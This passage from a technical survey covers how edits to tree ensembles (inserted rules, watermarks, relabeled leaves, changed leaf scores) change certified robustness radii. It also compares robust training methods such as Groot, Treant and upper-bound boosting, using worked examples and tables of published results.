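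In the original example forest, z = (0.6, 0.65) has the label B. Lowering f2 by 0.05 is enough to switch T2 and change the label to A, so r*(z) = 0.05. Since r*(x) = 0.30, the two radii add up to 0.35, which is the distance between x and z, and the bound holds with equality. Therefore, no edit that keeps both labels can raise r* at one of these inputs without lowering it at the other.

This means that when an edit puts a new label in the middle of ordinary data, the more robust the edited point is, the less robust its neighbours can be. After the first edit in the table, the point (0.3, 0.42) has label B and an r* of 0.02. It is 0.12 away from x, whose r* is the remaining 0.10. The "holes" that Chung and colleagues cut into a decision boundary have the same effect.

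Two inputs with different labels can both have a radius of r only if they are at least 2r apart. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* applies this condition to training data by removing the fewest records needed to leave any two with different labels at least 2r apart. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) starts from the same condition and points out that when the classes are too close together, there may be no classifier that is both correct and robust everywhere. Likewise, if a rule's box lies within 2r of an input that must keep another label, no edit can give both that input and the nearest point of the box a radius of r.

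### What the watermarking experiments measured

Watermarking is a useful test case because it deliberately makes trees wrong on chosen inputs. Calzavara and colleagues give each tree of a random forest one bit of the owner's signature. They draw a set of trigger inputs at random from the training data, which trees with bit 0 must predict correctly and trees with bit 1 must get wrong. They keep raising the weight of these inputs and regrowing the trees until every tree gives the predictions its bit requires. Trees that must be wrong tend to grow larger, so the method also limits the depth and number of leaves.

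They tested this on images of the digits 2 and 6, breast-cancer records and the ijcnn1 dataset. With half of the bits set to 1, the loss of accuracy was negligible as long as the trigger set made up no more than 2% of the training data. When they varied the share of 1s, the largest drop in accuracy was about two percentage points.

The lead on the trigger inputs must have shrunk much more. The forests had 70 to 90 trees, and if exactly half of them are wrong on an input, the vote is tied and a single tree switching decides the label. The trigger inputs are ordinary training records, so test inputs close to them probably lost votes too. Calzavara and colleagues did not measure this. They used the L-infinity distance only to find how far someone would have to distort a test input to forge a trigger set for a false signature. Forgery requires a particular pattern of votes from all the trees,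 which is a much stricter condition than a changed label.

For boosted trees, Chung and colleagues multiply accuracy by the share of watermarks that the model learned, which makes the two effects hard to separate. On two datasets of handwritten digits, however, the models learned every watermark taken from data outside the training set, so the product equals the accuracy. It was about 0.97 when the number of watermarks equalled 0.1% of the training set, and between 0.95 and 0.97 at 10%.

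Chung and colleagues also come close to measuring spillover. They selected twice as many candidate inputs as they needed, watermarked half of them and checked how many of the others kept their label. Their score combines this share with the share of watermarks learned. On wine-quality data, with candidates equal to 1% of the training set, the score was 1.00 for records near cluster centres but 0.58 for correctly classified records with the lowest confidence. Nearly all watermarks were learned on this dataset, so roughly four in ten of the untouched low-confidence records changed label, as one would expect if predictions with small leads change most easily. There were only about two dozen such records, so the exact figure is unreliable.

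In their results, "robustness" means the share of watermarks that survive further training. Neither they nor Zhao and colleagues measure how far an ordinary input must move before its label changes.

### No direct comparison for trees

No published study appears to compare certified radii in the same tree ensemble before and after an edit. Huang and colleagues estimated local robustness before and after their edit by random sampling, but only at the inputs the edit was meant to protect. In the thesis *Mitigating Unfairness and Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning*, Abebe trains trees to resist small changes to the input and, separately, makes a trained forest fairer by flipping the labels of selected leaves. Each flipped leaf changes a vote throughout its box, so it could also move the forest's decision boundary. Abebe leaves the connection between fairness and robustness to future research.

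The closest before-and-after comparison concerns neural networks. In *Edit at your own risk*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) edited image classifiers, for example to recognize vehicles on snow, and then tested them on corrupted (for example, blurred) images from the original task. The edited models were nearly always less accurate on these images than the originals. How much accuracy they lost depended on the editing method and the layer edited. Two edits with similar accuracy on the new task could differ in robustness.

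This supports the general warning that a model can lose robustness while staying accurate on clean data, but it is weak evidence about trees. Changing a layer's weights can affect the output for every image, whereas a test inserted in a tree affects only the inputs that reach it. Blurring is also a different kind of change from the smallest perturbation that flips a label.

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) computes certified radii for edited networks. It proves that an edit removes one skill and preserves others throughout a region and within a certified distance of it. On two toy models, the certified regions extend almost to the edited model's decision boundary. Applying this kind of proof to a model before and after an edit would give the missing comparison of robustness, and the verification tools for trees already exist.

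### When an edit does no harm

Some edits cannot reduce r* at a given input. Suppose an edit gives the label y to every input in K and leaves all other labels as they were, as rectification does. Take an input x outside K whose label is not y. After the edit, the inputs with a different label from x are the ones that had a different label before, plus all of K. So

new r*(x) = min(old r*(x), dist(x, K)).

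If K is at least as far from the input as the nearest existing label change, the edit does not reduce r*. This is why the last edit in the table leaves r* at 0.30.

Many of the random rules in the experiments by Huang and colleagues were probably harmless in this sense. If a rule fixes three features at random values and the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average distance from an input to the rule's box is about 0.54. The boosted models of Chen and colleagues had a much smaller average r* on breast-cancer data and handwritten digits, so the existing boundary would usually be closer than the rule. A rule an expert writes for realistic cases is more likely to lie close to real inputs. The formula also does not fully cover the white-box edits by Huang and colleagues, because those edits used partial rules, which can change labels outside K.

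An exact edit cannot weaken robustness at inputs outside K that already have the label y, whatever their distance from the rule. The edit can only change other labels to y, so r* at these inputs stays the same or grows.

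## Raising robustness by editing the trained ensemble

A robustness requirement at one input is a rule, so the kind of white-box edit that lowered r* in the example forest can also raise it. Two other kinds of repair change only the leaves' labels or scores, not the tests in the trees.

### Writing a ball into the trees

To make a forest robust at x, where the correct label is y, the editor writes the rule "every input in Ball(x, ε) gets the label y" into some of its trees. As with any rule, if more than half of the trees return y throughout the ball, they outvote the rest there, which certifies the prediction.

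Such a certificate is easy to check. For each tree, the checker finds the leaves whose boxes meet the ball and tests whether they all have the label y. If more than half of the trees pass, the forest is proven robust on the ball. This requires no search through combinations of leaves, although verification is NP-complete in general. A forest that fails the check may still be robust, so a verifier has to settle those cases. For instance, the original example forest returns A throughout the ball of size 0.25 around (0.3, 0.3), but only T2 votes A in the whole ball.

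Huang and colleagues state that an inserted leaf's interval (b − w, b + w] is enough for a ball of size d if w ≥ d. But the interval excludes its lower endpoint, so when w = d the lower threshold has to lie slightly below the ball.

### Repairing the example forest

The example forest needs a repair after the split version of the two-feature rule,

f1 ∈ (0.8, 1] and f2 ∈ (0.40, 0.45] ⇒ B.

The edit put the part about f2 in T1 and the part about f1 in T2. At x = (0.3, 0.3), r* fell from 0.30 to 0.10 because T1 and T3 now both vote B where f1 ≤ 0.2 and f2 is in the strip.

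The repair writes a ball of radius 0.25 into T1 and T3:

f1 ∈ [0.05, 0.55] and f2 ∈ [0.05, 0.55] ⇒ A.

Each of the two trees gets four new tests at its root. An input that passes all four goes to a new leaf labeled A, and any other input continues into the old tree. The lower thresholds are 0.049 instead of 0.05.

T1 and T3 now vote A everywhere in the ball. That is two of the three votes, so r* at x is at least 0.25 again. The rule also still holds. Its box requires f1 above 0.8, and the new tests send such inputs into the old trees, where T1 and T2 vote B as before.

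With lower thresholds of exactly 0.05, the repair would have failed at the edge point (0.05, 0.42), which is 0.25 away from x. That point would have fallen outside the new leaves, and T1 and T3 would still have voted B there. With thresholds of 0.049, the nearest input labeled B is 0.251 away.

T2 already votes A throughout this ball, so editing either T1 or T3 would have been enough. Editing both gives A all three votes in the ball. If only one were edited, A would lead by just one vote in parts of the ball.

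The repair changes the label on about 0.75% of the input space, all inside the new box. It therefore leaves r* at 0.1 for the point (0.7, 0.1), where the split rule had lowered it from 0.5. It also makes some inputs less robust. The point (0.04, 0.425) keeps the label B, but its r* drops from 0.025 to 0.009 because the new region labeled A begins right beside it.

A ball no larger than the original r* of 0.30 restores only labels that the forest had before the rule. The rule's box is 0.5 away from x, so the editor could use a larger ball and raise r* above 0.30. However, a ball of size 0.5 contains points such as (0.6, 0.65), which the original forest labels B, and the repair would overwrite those labels without any evidence that they were wrong.

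No such repair is possible for the one-feature rule, f2 ∈ (0.40, 0.45] ⇒ B. Its box is 0.10 away from x, so r* at x cannot exceed 0.10 while the rule holds. Writing the same ball into T1 and T3 would raise r* to 0.25, but these two trees would outvote T2 inside the strip, and the rule would fail on half of its box. Before writing in a ball, an editor should therefore compute the distance from its center to the box of every rule with a different label. The smallest of these distances is the largest radius that leaves all the rules intact.

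### The experiment on 200 training records

Huang and colleagues tested this kind of repair on their six datasets. They chose 200 training records at random, drew a large number of points, for example 50,000, from the ball around each one, and averaged the share of points that kept the required label. These are the scores for the original forest and for both edits, with clean accuracy beside them:

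| Dataset | Ball size | Sampled robustness: original | Retrained | White-box | Clean accuracy: original | Retrained | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.6 | 0.956 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| Breast cancer | 0.5 | 0.942 | 0.954 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.947 |
| RNA sequences | 0.05 | 0.919 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.960 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.01 | 0.937 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.947 | 0.942 |
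| Sensorless | 0.01 | 0.928 | 0.951 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Microsoft malware | 0.1 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.694 |

The white-box edit scored 1.000 on every dataset, as expected from the majority argument if the inserted intervals are wide enough. That argument is stronger evidence than the sampled scores, since sampling can miss a small region where the label changes. Retraining has no such guarantee because it adds only the record itself to the training data, so the labels in the ball around it depend on the new trees' thresholds. Retraining still raised the score on the handwritten digits from 0.937 to 0.997.

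Accuracy fell most on the malware data, from 0.710 to 0.694, a net increase of about 340 errors among 21,000 test records. Retraining reached the same robustness score on these data without any loss of accuracy.

Huang and colleagues don't report whether predictions became more or less stable around other inputs. It is also unclear how much of the gain in the robustness score reflects more stable predictions. They define local robustness by the forest's own prediction at x, but they explain the perfect white-box score by saying that all perturbed inputs get the true label. If the score counts true labels, a misclassified record scores close to zero before the edit, however stable its prediction is. This would explain why the original malware forest has a robustness of only 0.725, close to its clean accuracy. Part of the improvement would then come from correcting errors on the 200 records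 rather than from moving the boundary away from records that were already classified correctly.

Huang and colleagues also compared their edits with forests grown by the method in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, which accounts for perturbations when choosing each split. Those forests scored 0.985 on breast cancer, 0.865 on RNA sequences and 0.790 on malware, each lower than the white-box edit's score. The comparison favours the edit because robust training is meant to protect all the training data, while the score covers only the repaired records. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less efficient at improving robustness overall.

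The result for RNA sequences probably reflects accuracy more than stability. The robust forest had a clean accuracy of 0.863, almost the same as its robustness score, while the ordinary forest had a clean accuracy of 0.961. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* reports a similar drop for boosted trees, from 0.965 to 0.880, when training allowed for perturbations of 0.2. Huang and colleagues tested balls of size 0.05 but do not state the size they used in training. If they also used 0.2, the robust forest lost accuracy because it was trained to withstand perturbations four times as large as those tested.

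They left out the three datasets with more than two classes because they considered robust training effective only for two. This is too pessimistic, at least for boosted trees. In the 2019 experiments, robust training on ten-class handwritten digits raised the average distance an attack had to move an input from 0.072 to 0.373, with accuracy unchanged at 0.980. On Sensorless, which has 11 classes, the distance rose from 0.023 to 0.035, and accuracy fell from 0.997 to 0.987.

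### Relabeling the leaves

Assigning labels one ball at a time does not determine which record's label to use where two balls with different labels overlap. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling*, solve this problem for all of a tree's training records at once. They keep every test in the tree and change only the labels of its leaves.

A training record counts as robustly correct if every leaf that it can reach within its ball has the record's label. Two records with different labels can't both be robustly correct if they can reach the same leaf. For two classes, the algorithm has four steps:

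1. For each record, list the leaves whose boxes meet its ball.
2. Draw a graph with one node per record, and connect two records if they have different labels and can reach the same leaf.
3. Find the smallest set of records that includes at least one end of every connection, which is called a minimum vertex cover, and set these records aside.
4. Give each leaf the label of the remaining records that can reach it.

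No conflict arises in the last step, because no two remaining records with different labels share a leaf. The result is also the best possible. Under any labeling of the leaves, the records that are not robustly correct must cover every connection, so there are at least as many of them as there are records in the smallest cover.

Finding a minimum vertex cover is hard for graphs in general, but here every connection joins records from two different classes. Kőnig's theorem therefore gives the cover from a maximum matching, the largest set of connections in which no two share a record, and fast algorithms can find such a matching. With n records, m features and L leaves, the whole procedure takes time proportional to at most nmL + n²L + n^2.5. Trying every labeling would take 2^L attempts, about four billion for a tree with 32 leaves.

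The method can undo a knowledge rule, as a small example shows. A tree tests only f2 and returns B for values in (0.40, 0.45], where an editor has written in a rule, and A everywhere else. The four training records below can each move by up to 0.05:

| f2 | Label | Leaves within reach | Robustly correct before | After relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | A | lower, strip | no | yes |
| 0.42 | B | lower, strip, upper | no | no |
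| 0.48 | A | strip, upper | no | yes |
| 0.70 | A | upper | yes | yes |

The record at 0.42 shares a leaf with each of the other three, so it alone forms the smallest cover. Relabeling then gives every leaf the label A, so the tree no longer follows the rule. Three records are now robustly correct instead of one, but the tree misclassifies the fourth.

An editor could protect the rule by keeping the strip's label fixed and setting aside every record labeled A that can reach the strip. The same algorithm would then find the best labels for the other leaves. In this example, only one record could then be robustly correct, two fewer than if the rule were not protected.

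Vos and Verwer tested relabeling on ten datasets with two classes, such as banknotes, sonar signals and wine. They scaled the features to the range 0 to 1, used ball sizes from 0.005 to 0.1, and computed verified accuracy exactly. The single trees had a depth of at most 5, and each ensemble had 100 trees. Averaged over the ten datasets, their results are:

| Model | Verified accuracy before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
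|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Boosted trees | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Single Groot tree | 0.76 | 0.78 | – | – |
| Groot forest | 0.74 | 0.80 | – | – |

Relabeling raised verified accuracy for every ensemble on every dataset. The relabeled Groot forests, whose training already accounts for perturbations, had the highest verified accuracy on eight of the ten datasets. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* instead removes conflicting records before training, and relabeling did better than this method in 28 of 30 comparisons. Removing records does not stop the learning algorithm from putting thresholds too close to the remaining records.

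Some of these gains have little practical value. On a dataset for predicting whether chemicals biodegrade, relabeling raised the verified accuracy of an ordinary random forest from 0.173 to 0.663, but its clean accuracy fell from 0.868 to 0.663, the share of the larger class. The relabeled forest apparently gave every input the same label, which made it perfectly robust but unable to distinguish the classes. On the wine data, the clean accuracy of boosted trees fell from 0.774 to 0.494, below the accuracy of about 0.63 from always choosing the larger class. On the two breast-cancer datasets, however, boosted trees improved in both verified and clean accuracy.

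The optimality proof covers only a single tree, and relabeling each tree of a forest separately can change leaves that needed no repair. In the original example forest, T1 and T3 can each switch to B in the ball of size 0.25 around (0.3, 0.3), but never at the same point, so the forest is already robust there. A method that repairs one tree at a time may still relabel a leaf in both trees to protect this input.

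Relabeling has an advantage over inserting boxes because it adds no tests. The trees stay the same size, or shrink if neighbouring leaves end up with the same label and can be merged, so later verification should not become harder because of added size or depth.

### Changing leaf scores until no faults turn up

The third kind of repair comes from AI planning, where a policy chooses an action in each state. A tree-ensemble policy scores every action and picks the highest. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues look for faults. A fault is a decision made while safety can still be guaranteed, but with at least one possible outcome after which it no longer can. If a car hits an obstacle, the fault may have come much earlier, when the car began to drive too fast to brake in time.

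Their method repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy from many starting states, steering chance events towards failure, and collect the runs that fail.
2. Find the faults in those runs.
3. Change the leaf scores so that the policy chooses a different action in every faulty state found so far.
4. When no new faults turn up, run a verifier. If it finds another run that fails, return to step 2.

The default verifier comes from *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues), which extends a method for neural policies to trees.

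The third step is a mixed-integer linear program. If the policy chose action a in a faulty state s, the new scores v′ must satisfy

Σ v′(leaf, a) < max over b ≠ a of Σ v′(leaf, b),

where each sum runs over the leaves that s reaches, one in each tree, and b over the other actions available in s. Among all solutions, the solver picks one with the smallest total change in the scores. Only leaves that some faulty state reaches can change.

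No solution exists if two faulty states reach the same leaves in every tree and have the same two actions available, but each needs a different one. The method then adds a tree that separates the two states. The new tree's scores start at zero, so it has no effect until the solver changes them. Cascioli and colleagues prove that a solution exists after finitely many such additions.

The loop was tested on 21 planning problems, from stacking blocks to driving a truck on icy roads, with ensembles of 20 trees. It finished on 19. On 18 of those, it reduced the share of starting states with possible failures, often drastically, and the remaining problem has no safe policy. On 14 problems, the final evaluation found no starting state from which the policy was unsafe. The verifiers proved safety for six of these and ran out of time or memory on the other eight.

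Changing the scores of existing leaves can also fix faults that nobody has found. For comparison, Cascioli and colleagues added a separate tree for each fault, which changes the decision only in that exact state. On one truck problem with 14,185 faults, the policy was unsafe from 80.9% of the starting states. Adding trees left this figure unchanged, while changing leaf scores lowered it to 0.3%.

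The same sharing of leaves can also lower a policy's success rate. On a block-stacking problem, the loop fixed one fault, and the share of runs that reached their goal fell from 92.0% to 77.7%. The extra tree fixed the same fault, made the policy just as safe in the evaluation, and left the success rate at 92.8%. On a second block-stacking problem, the loop lowered the success rate from 91.8% to 37.3%. Cascioli and colleagues name block stacking as the only exception to their finding that making a policy safer does not reduce its performance, but success also fell on an icy-road problem, from 17.2% to 13.8%.

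Cascioli and colleagues apply their constraints to single states. An editor could use the same loop to raise r*, although they did not test this. The editor would use a verifier to find a changed prediction in the ball, add a constraint to correct it, solve, and repeat. Correcting one input corrects its whole cell, and a ball meets only finitely many cells, so the loop must end unless the constraints conflict with other labels that the editor wants to keep.

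The example forest shows what could go wrong. Take it as it was before the box repair, with the split rule in place, and count each vote for B as +1 and each vote for A as −1. In the ball of size 0.25 around x, a verifier finds the cell where f1 ≤ 0.2 and f2 lies in the strip. The scores there are +1 from T1, −1 from T2 and +1 from T3, so the sum is +1. Lowering one score by 1.1 makes the sum −0.1 and restores the label A. Assume that the editor inserted the strip in T1 below the test f1 ≤ 0.5, as the white-box method would. There are then at least two ways to do it:

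| Leaf changed from +1 to −0.1 | r* at x | Rule still holds | Share of input space with a new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: f1 ≤ 0.5 and f2 in (0.40, 0.45] | at least 0.25 | yes | 1% |
| T3: f1 ≤ 0.2 | at least 0.25 | yes | 9% |

The change to T3 also changes the label from B to A wherever f1 ≤ 0.2 and f2 > 0.6, which is outside the ball. Both changes are the same size, so the solver may return either one. Keeping the change in scores small therefore does not guarantee a small change in predictions.

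Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, avoid this problem with a different kind of model, which assigns one action to each box-shaped cell. After a failed verification, their method changes the actions only in selected cells and verifies again. In a tree ensemble, many cells share each leaf score, so changing only selected cells requires inserting new tests, as in the box repair of T1 and T3.

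## Retraining for robustness and for fast verification

Most of the repairs in the previous section keep the trees' original thresholds. If many of those thresholds lie close to the data, it can be better to regrow the trees and account for perturbations when choosing the thresholds. Training can also restrict the thresholds so that a verifier does not have to search through combinations of leaves, although a later edit can easily break this restriction.

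### Adding adversarial examples between boosting rounds

After each round of boosting, Kantchelian and colleagues perturbed training records until the current trees misclassified them, added the perturbed copies to the training data with their correct labels, and grew the next tree. Finding the perturbations with the exact program was too slow, so they used an approximate attack that changes as few features as possible.

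The finished model was more robust than an ordinary model to changes in a few features, but noticeably less robust under other distances, including L-infinity. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* suggests that the order of boosting may be the cause. Examples found in later rounds affect only later trees, so the fragile trees from the first rounds stay in the model. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, instead conclude that the training perturbations have to resemble those the model will face.

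A later experiment supports the second explanation. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* repeats the procedure with an L-infinity attack and equal numbers of original and perturbed records. Verified accuracy at ε = 0.3 rose from 10.4% to 84.9% for images of the digits 2 and 6, but on one road-sign dataset it fell from 94.0% to 91.6%. A more basic weakness of the procedure is that an attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the model trains against a lower bound on its worst-case loss.

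### Scoring a split by its worst case

An ordinary tree grows by trying many thresholds at each node and keeping the one that best separates the labels. A common measure is the Gini impurity. For a group of records with a share p of label A and 1 − p of label B, it is

G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)².

This is 0 if all the labels agree and 0.5 if the group is evenly mixed. The score of a split is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by the number of records in each, and lower is better.

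*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* changes only how splits are scored. A record within ε of the threshold may fall on either side, so for each split the algorithm looks for the assignment of these records that gives the worst score. It then picks the split whose worst score is best.

Suppose that ten training records, five labeled A and five labeled B, reach a node, and that ε = 0.1. The node can use the test from T1 or the one from T2:

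| Split | Certainly left | Within 0.1 of the threshold | Certainly right | Ordinary score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 ≤ 0.5 | 2 A | 3 A on the left, 3 B on the right | 2 B | 0 | 0.50 |
| f2 ≤ 0.6 | 4 A, 1 B | none | 1 A, 4 B | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Ordinary training chooses f1, which separates the labels perfectly. But if the three nearby records labeled A move right and two of the nearby records labeled B move left, the left side holds two records of each label and the right side three of each, so the split gives no information about the label. Robust training chooses f2. The accuracy of the f2 split is 80% with or without an attack, while that of the f1 split falls from 100% to 40% under attack.

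The six nearby records have 2⁶ = 64 possible assignments, and each further record doubles that number. Finding the worst assignment is NP-hard for scores in general, and training would have to do it for every threshold of every feature. For the Gini impurity and the similar information gain, however, the score depends only on how many records of each label are on each side. It gets worse as the fraction of As that go left approaches the fraction of Bs that go left, so the algorithm looks for the counts that bring these two fractions as close together as possible.

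In a boosted tree, each record has its own influence on the score, so counting the records on each side isn't enough to find the worst score. The algorithm tries only four cases: no record moves, all nearby records go left, all go right, or all switch sides. For the f1 split, the Gini scores in these cases are 0, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.48. The algorithm therefore estimates the worst score as 0.48 instead of 0.50, and still chooses f2.

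This rough estimate worked well on the digits 2 and 6. With 1,000 boosted trees, the average r* rose from 0.064 to 0.315, and accuracy fell only from 0.998 to 0.997. The robust trees had a depth of 6 instead of 4, and several other datasets also needed deeper trees to stay accurate. On the particle-collision data, accuracy fell from 0.760 to 0.709 even though the depth was the same.

### Groot's formula for the worst score

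Groot finds the worst Gini score without a search. Let L_A and L_B be the numbers of records that are certainly on the left, R_A and R_B the numbers that are certainly on the right, and I_A and I_B the numbers that can go either way. If y of the movable As and x of the movable Bs end up on the left, the score is proportional to

(L_A + y)(L_B + x) / (L_A + L_B + x + y) + (R_A + I_A − y)(R_B + I_B − x) / (R_A + R_B + I_A + I_B − x − y).

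Vos and Verwer prove that this function is concave in x and y, so any point where both its derivatives are zero is a maximum. These points form a line, and their equation for it simplifies to

(L_A + y) / N_A = (L_B + x) / N_B,

where N_A and N_B are the total numbers of As and Bs at the node. These are the equal shares from before. Groot takes the point on this line closest to the unperturbed numbers and rounds it to whole records, which takes the same short time however many records there are.

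For the split on f1, the line is 2 + y = x. Without an attack, y = 3 and x = 0, and the closest point on the line is y = 0.5 and x = 2.5. Rounding both down gives the assignment described above, with 2 A and 2 B on the left. Rounding both up gives 3 A and 3 B on the left, which also scores 0.50.

Groot also tries more thresholds than ordinary training. If a record has the value 3.3 and can move by 0.2, Groot tries 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5, because the record can cross only thresholds between 3.1 and 3.5. The time to grow a tree on n records scales as n log n, as in ordinary training.

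The user can set a different limit for each feature, allow changes in only one direction, or let only one class move. The last option suits fraud detection, since honest customers have no reason to make their payments look fraudulent. If only the Bs can move in the example, the worst score of the f1 split is 0.375. The user can also set the share of attackers assumed to try to evade the model, which trades robustness against clean accuracy.

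Vos and Verwer compared single trees of depth 4 on 14 datasets with ε = 0.1. Average verified accuracy was about 0.56 for ordinary trees and 0.77 for Groot. Treant, which uses a numerical solver to minimize the worst-case loss, also reached 0.77 but took about 100 times as long as Groot. On a spam dataset, verified accuracy was 0.340 for the ordinary tree, 0.874 for Groot and 0.837 for Treant. On a sonar dataset, it was 0.049 for the ordinary tree, 0.432 for Groot and 0.500 for Treant.

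Groot passes each training record to only one side of a split, even if an attacker could push it to either side, so later splits on the other side are chosen without that record. Treant adds a condition that keeps trees from becoming less robust as they grow deeper, and Vos and Verwer suggest that this may explain why Treant did better on some datasets.

### Boosting against an upper bound

A robust split accounts for how records can move within the new tree. In the boosted version, however, each record's influence still depends on the earlier trees' output for the unperturbed input. Andriushchenko and Hein also account for how an attacker can change the earlier trees' output.

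Each record x has a label y = +1 or −1. Its loss under the model F is exp(−yF(x)), which is small if the model gives the right label by a wide margin. Each new tree should reduce the sum, over all records, of the largest loss an attacker can cause within the ball around the record. Computing these losses exactly is too hard for tree ensembles, so Andriushchenko and Hein use the summed bound from the section on perturbations, which finds the worst score of each tree separately and adds them. Putting this sum into the loss gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which training minimizes.

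Take the example forest at (0.3, 0.3), where the correct label is A, with a ball of size 0.25. Count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1:

| | Sum of votes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 3 | 0.05 |
| True worst case | 1 | 0.37 |
| Each tree's worst vote, added up | −1 | 2.72 |

Ordinary boosting would give almost no weight to this record, but training against the bound gives it about 55 times as much. This is overcautious, because the forest is already robust at this record.

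In practice, training against the bound removes most of this slack. On images of the digits 2 and 6, the bound certified 95.9% of the test set for the robust model, and an exact solver certified 96.2%. For an ordinary model, the figures were 0% and 10.4%. After robust training, a simple sum can therefore provide most of the certificates that an exact solver would.

At each node, the algorithm chooses a feature, a threshold and the scores of the two sides. For a given threshold, the bound is a convex function of these scores, so the algorithm can reliably find their best values. It then prunes the finished tree to make sure adding it lowers the bound over all training records. Its running time grows as n², compared with n log n for ordinary boosting.

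These are verified accuracies for boosted trees of depth 4, computed with an exact solver:

| Dataset | Ball size | Ordinary training | Adversarial examples | Robust splits | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 19.0% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 93.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 44.8% | 53.2% | 59.7% | 64.3% |
| RNA sequences | 0.025 | 62.4% | 75.2% | 75.8% | 78.7% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 10.4% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 96.2% |
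| Road signs | 0.031 | 94.0% | 91.6% | 90.3% | 95.3% |

Training against the upper bound gave the best result on all eight datasets in the experiment. Clean accuracy stayed at 99.3% on breast cancer but fell from 96.6% to 93.1% on RNA sequences and from 77.3% to 72.7% on diabetes.

The gain comes from where the robust model's thresholds lie. Over 80% of pixels in the digit images are fully black or fully white, with values of 0 or 1. Ordinary trees often have thresholds close to 0 or 1, so a tiny change in brightness can push a pixel across them. Nearly all of the robust model's thresholds lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so changing a black or white pixel by less than 0.3 can't push it across them. Training on adversarial examples didn't move the thresholds away from 0 and 1 in this way.

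For boosted stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein can minimize the exact worst-case loss. This took about four times as long as using the bound and gave nearly the same results.

### The best that training can achieve

All of these methods choose one split at a time, and the best split at a node may not lead to the best tree. Vos and Verwer (2022), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, have a solver choose all the features, thresholds and labels of a single tree together. The solver minimizes the number of records that can reach a leaf with the wrong label. This single minimization replaces the usual alternation between finding the worst perturbations and improving the model.

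This can make a large difference on artificial data. If a record has the label A when exactly one of two features is high, no first split separates the labels at all, and both Groot and Treant fail, but the solver finds the right tree. On eight real datasets, the gain was small. Given 30 minutes per tree, the best version of the solver, which starts from Groot's tree, reached an average verified accuracy of 0.735, and the weakest of the eight methods reached 0.692. On the training data, Groot's trees had at least 92% of the optimal verified accuracy in all but one case, where they had about 87%. However, the solver could prove optimality on most datasets only up to depth 2, so we can conclude little about deep trees from these results, and nothing about ensembles.

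Vos and Verwer also compute a limit that holds for any classifier. They draw a graph with one node per record and connect two records if they have different labels and their balls overlap. No classifier can be robustly correct on two connected records at once, so a maximum matching gives the smallest number of failures, as in the relabeling method. Here, though, the connections depend only on the data and not on the leaves of a particular tree.

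The four records from the relabeling example have f2 values of 0.37 (A), 0.42 (B), 0.48 (A) and 0.70 (A), and ε = 0.05. The balls around 0.37 and 0.48 both overlap the one around 0.42, and there are no other conflicts. The maximum matching contains one pair, so at most three of the four records can be robustly correct. Relabeling already reached this maximum by labeling every leaf A.

If a knowledge rule requires the label B at 0.42, the conflicting records at 0.37 and 0.48 can't be robustly correct as long as the one at 0.42 is. That leaves two records, at 0.42 and 0.70. Retraining can make both robustly correct by widening the strip labeled B from (0.40, 0.45] to (0.36, 0.47]. Relabeling with the strip protected could make only one robustly correct, because it can't move a threshold. Before any retraining, an editor could therefore compute the limit with the rule's examples included to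 see how much robustness the rule rules out.

The limit also helps to interpret experiments. In the 14-dataset comparison of 2020, ordinary trees and Groot had the same verified accuracy on blood-donation records, 0.769. The graph shows that at ε = 0.1, no classifier can do better on these data than always predicting the larger class, so the methods probably tied because neither could improve further. This differs from the explanation given at the time, which was that the classes lie far apart.

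### Accuracy and training time compared

Gerlach and colleagues also compared the accuracy and training time of the eight methods whose verification times they measured. For each dataset, they looked for a ball size at which an attack turns about 10% of an ordinary random forest's correct predictions into wrong ones. They tuned the perturbation size used in training along with each method's other settings. The table gives the median verified accuracy over seven runs and the range of training times across the datasets. A dash means a method did not finish or ran into other problems.

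| Method | Wine | Malware | Radar signals | German credit | Card fraud | Income | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball size | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.00015 | 0.0033 | |
| Ordinary forest | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.04–0.6 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.1–2.2 s |
| Groot forest | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.4–3.2 s |
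| Forest with robust splits | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.15–4.1 s |
| Forest with noisy data | 0.84 | – | 0.88 | 0.50 | – | – | 0.09–1.7 s |
| Treant forest | 0.77 | – | 0.88 | 0.66 | – | – | 539–2,905 s |
| Boosted stumps, robust loss | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 11–2,823 s |
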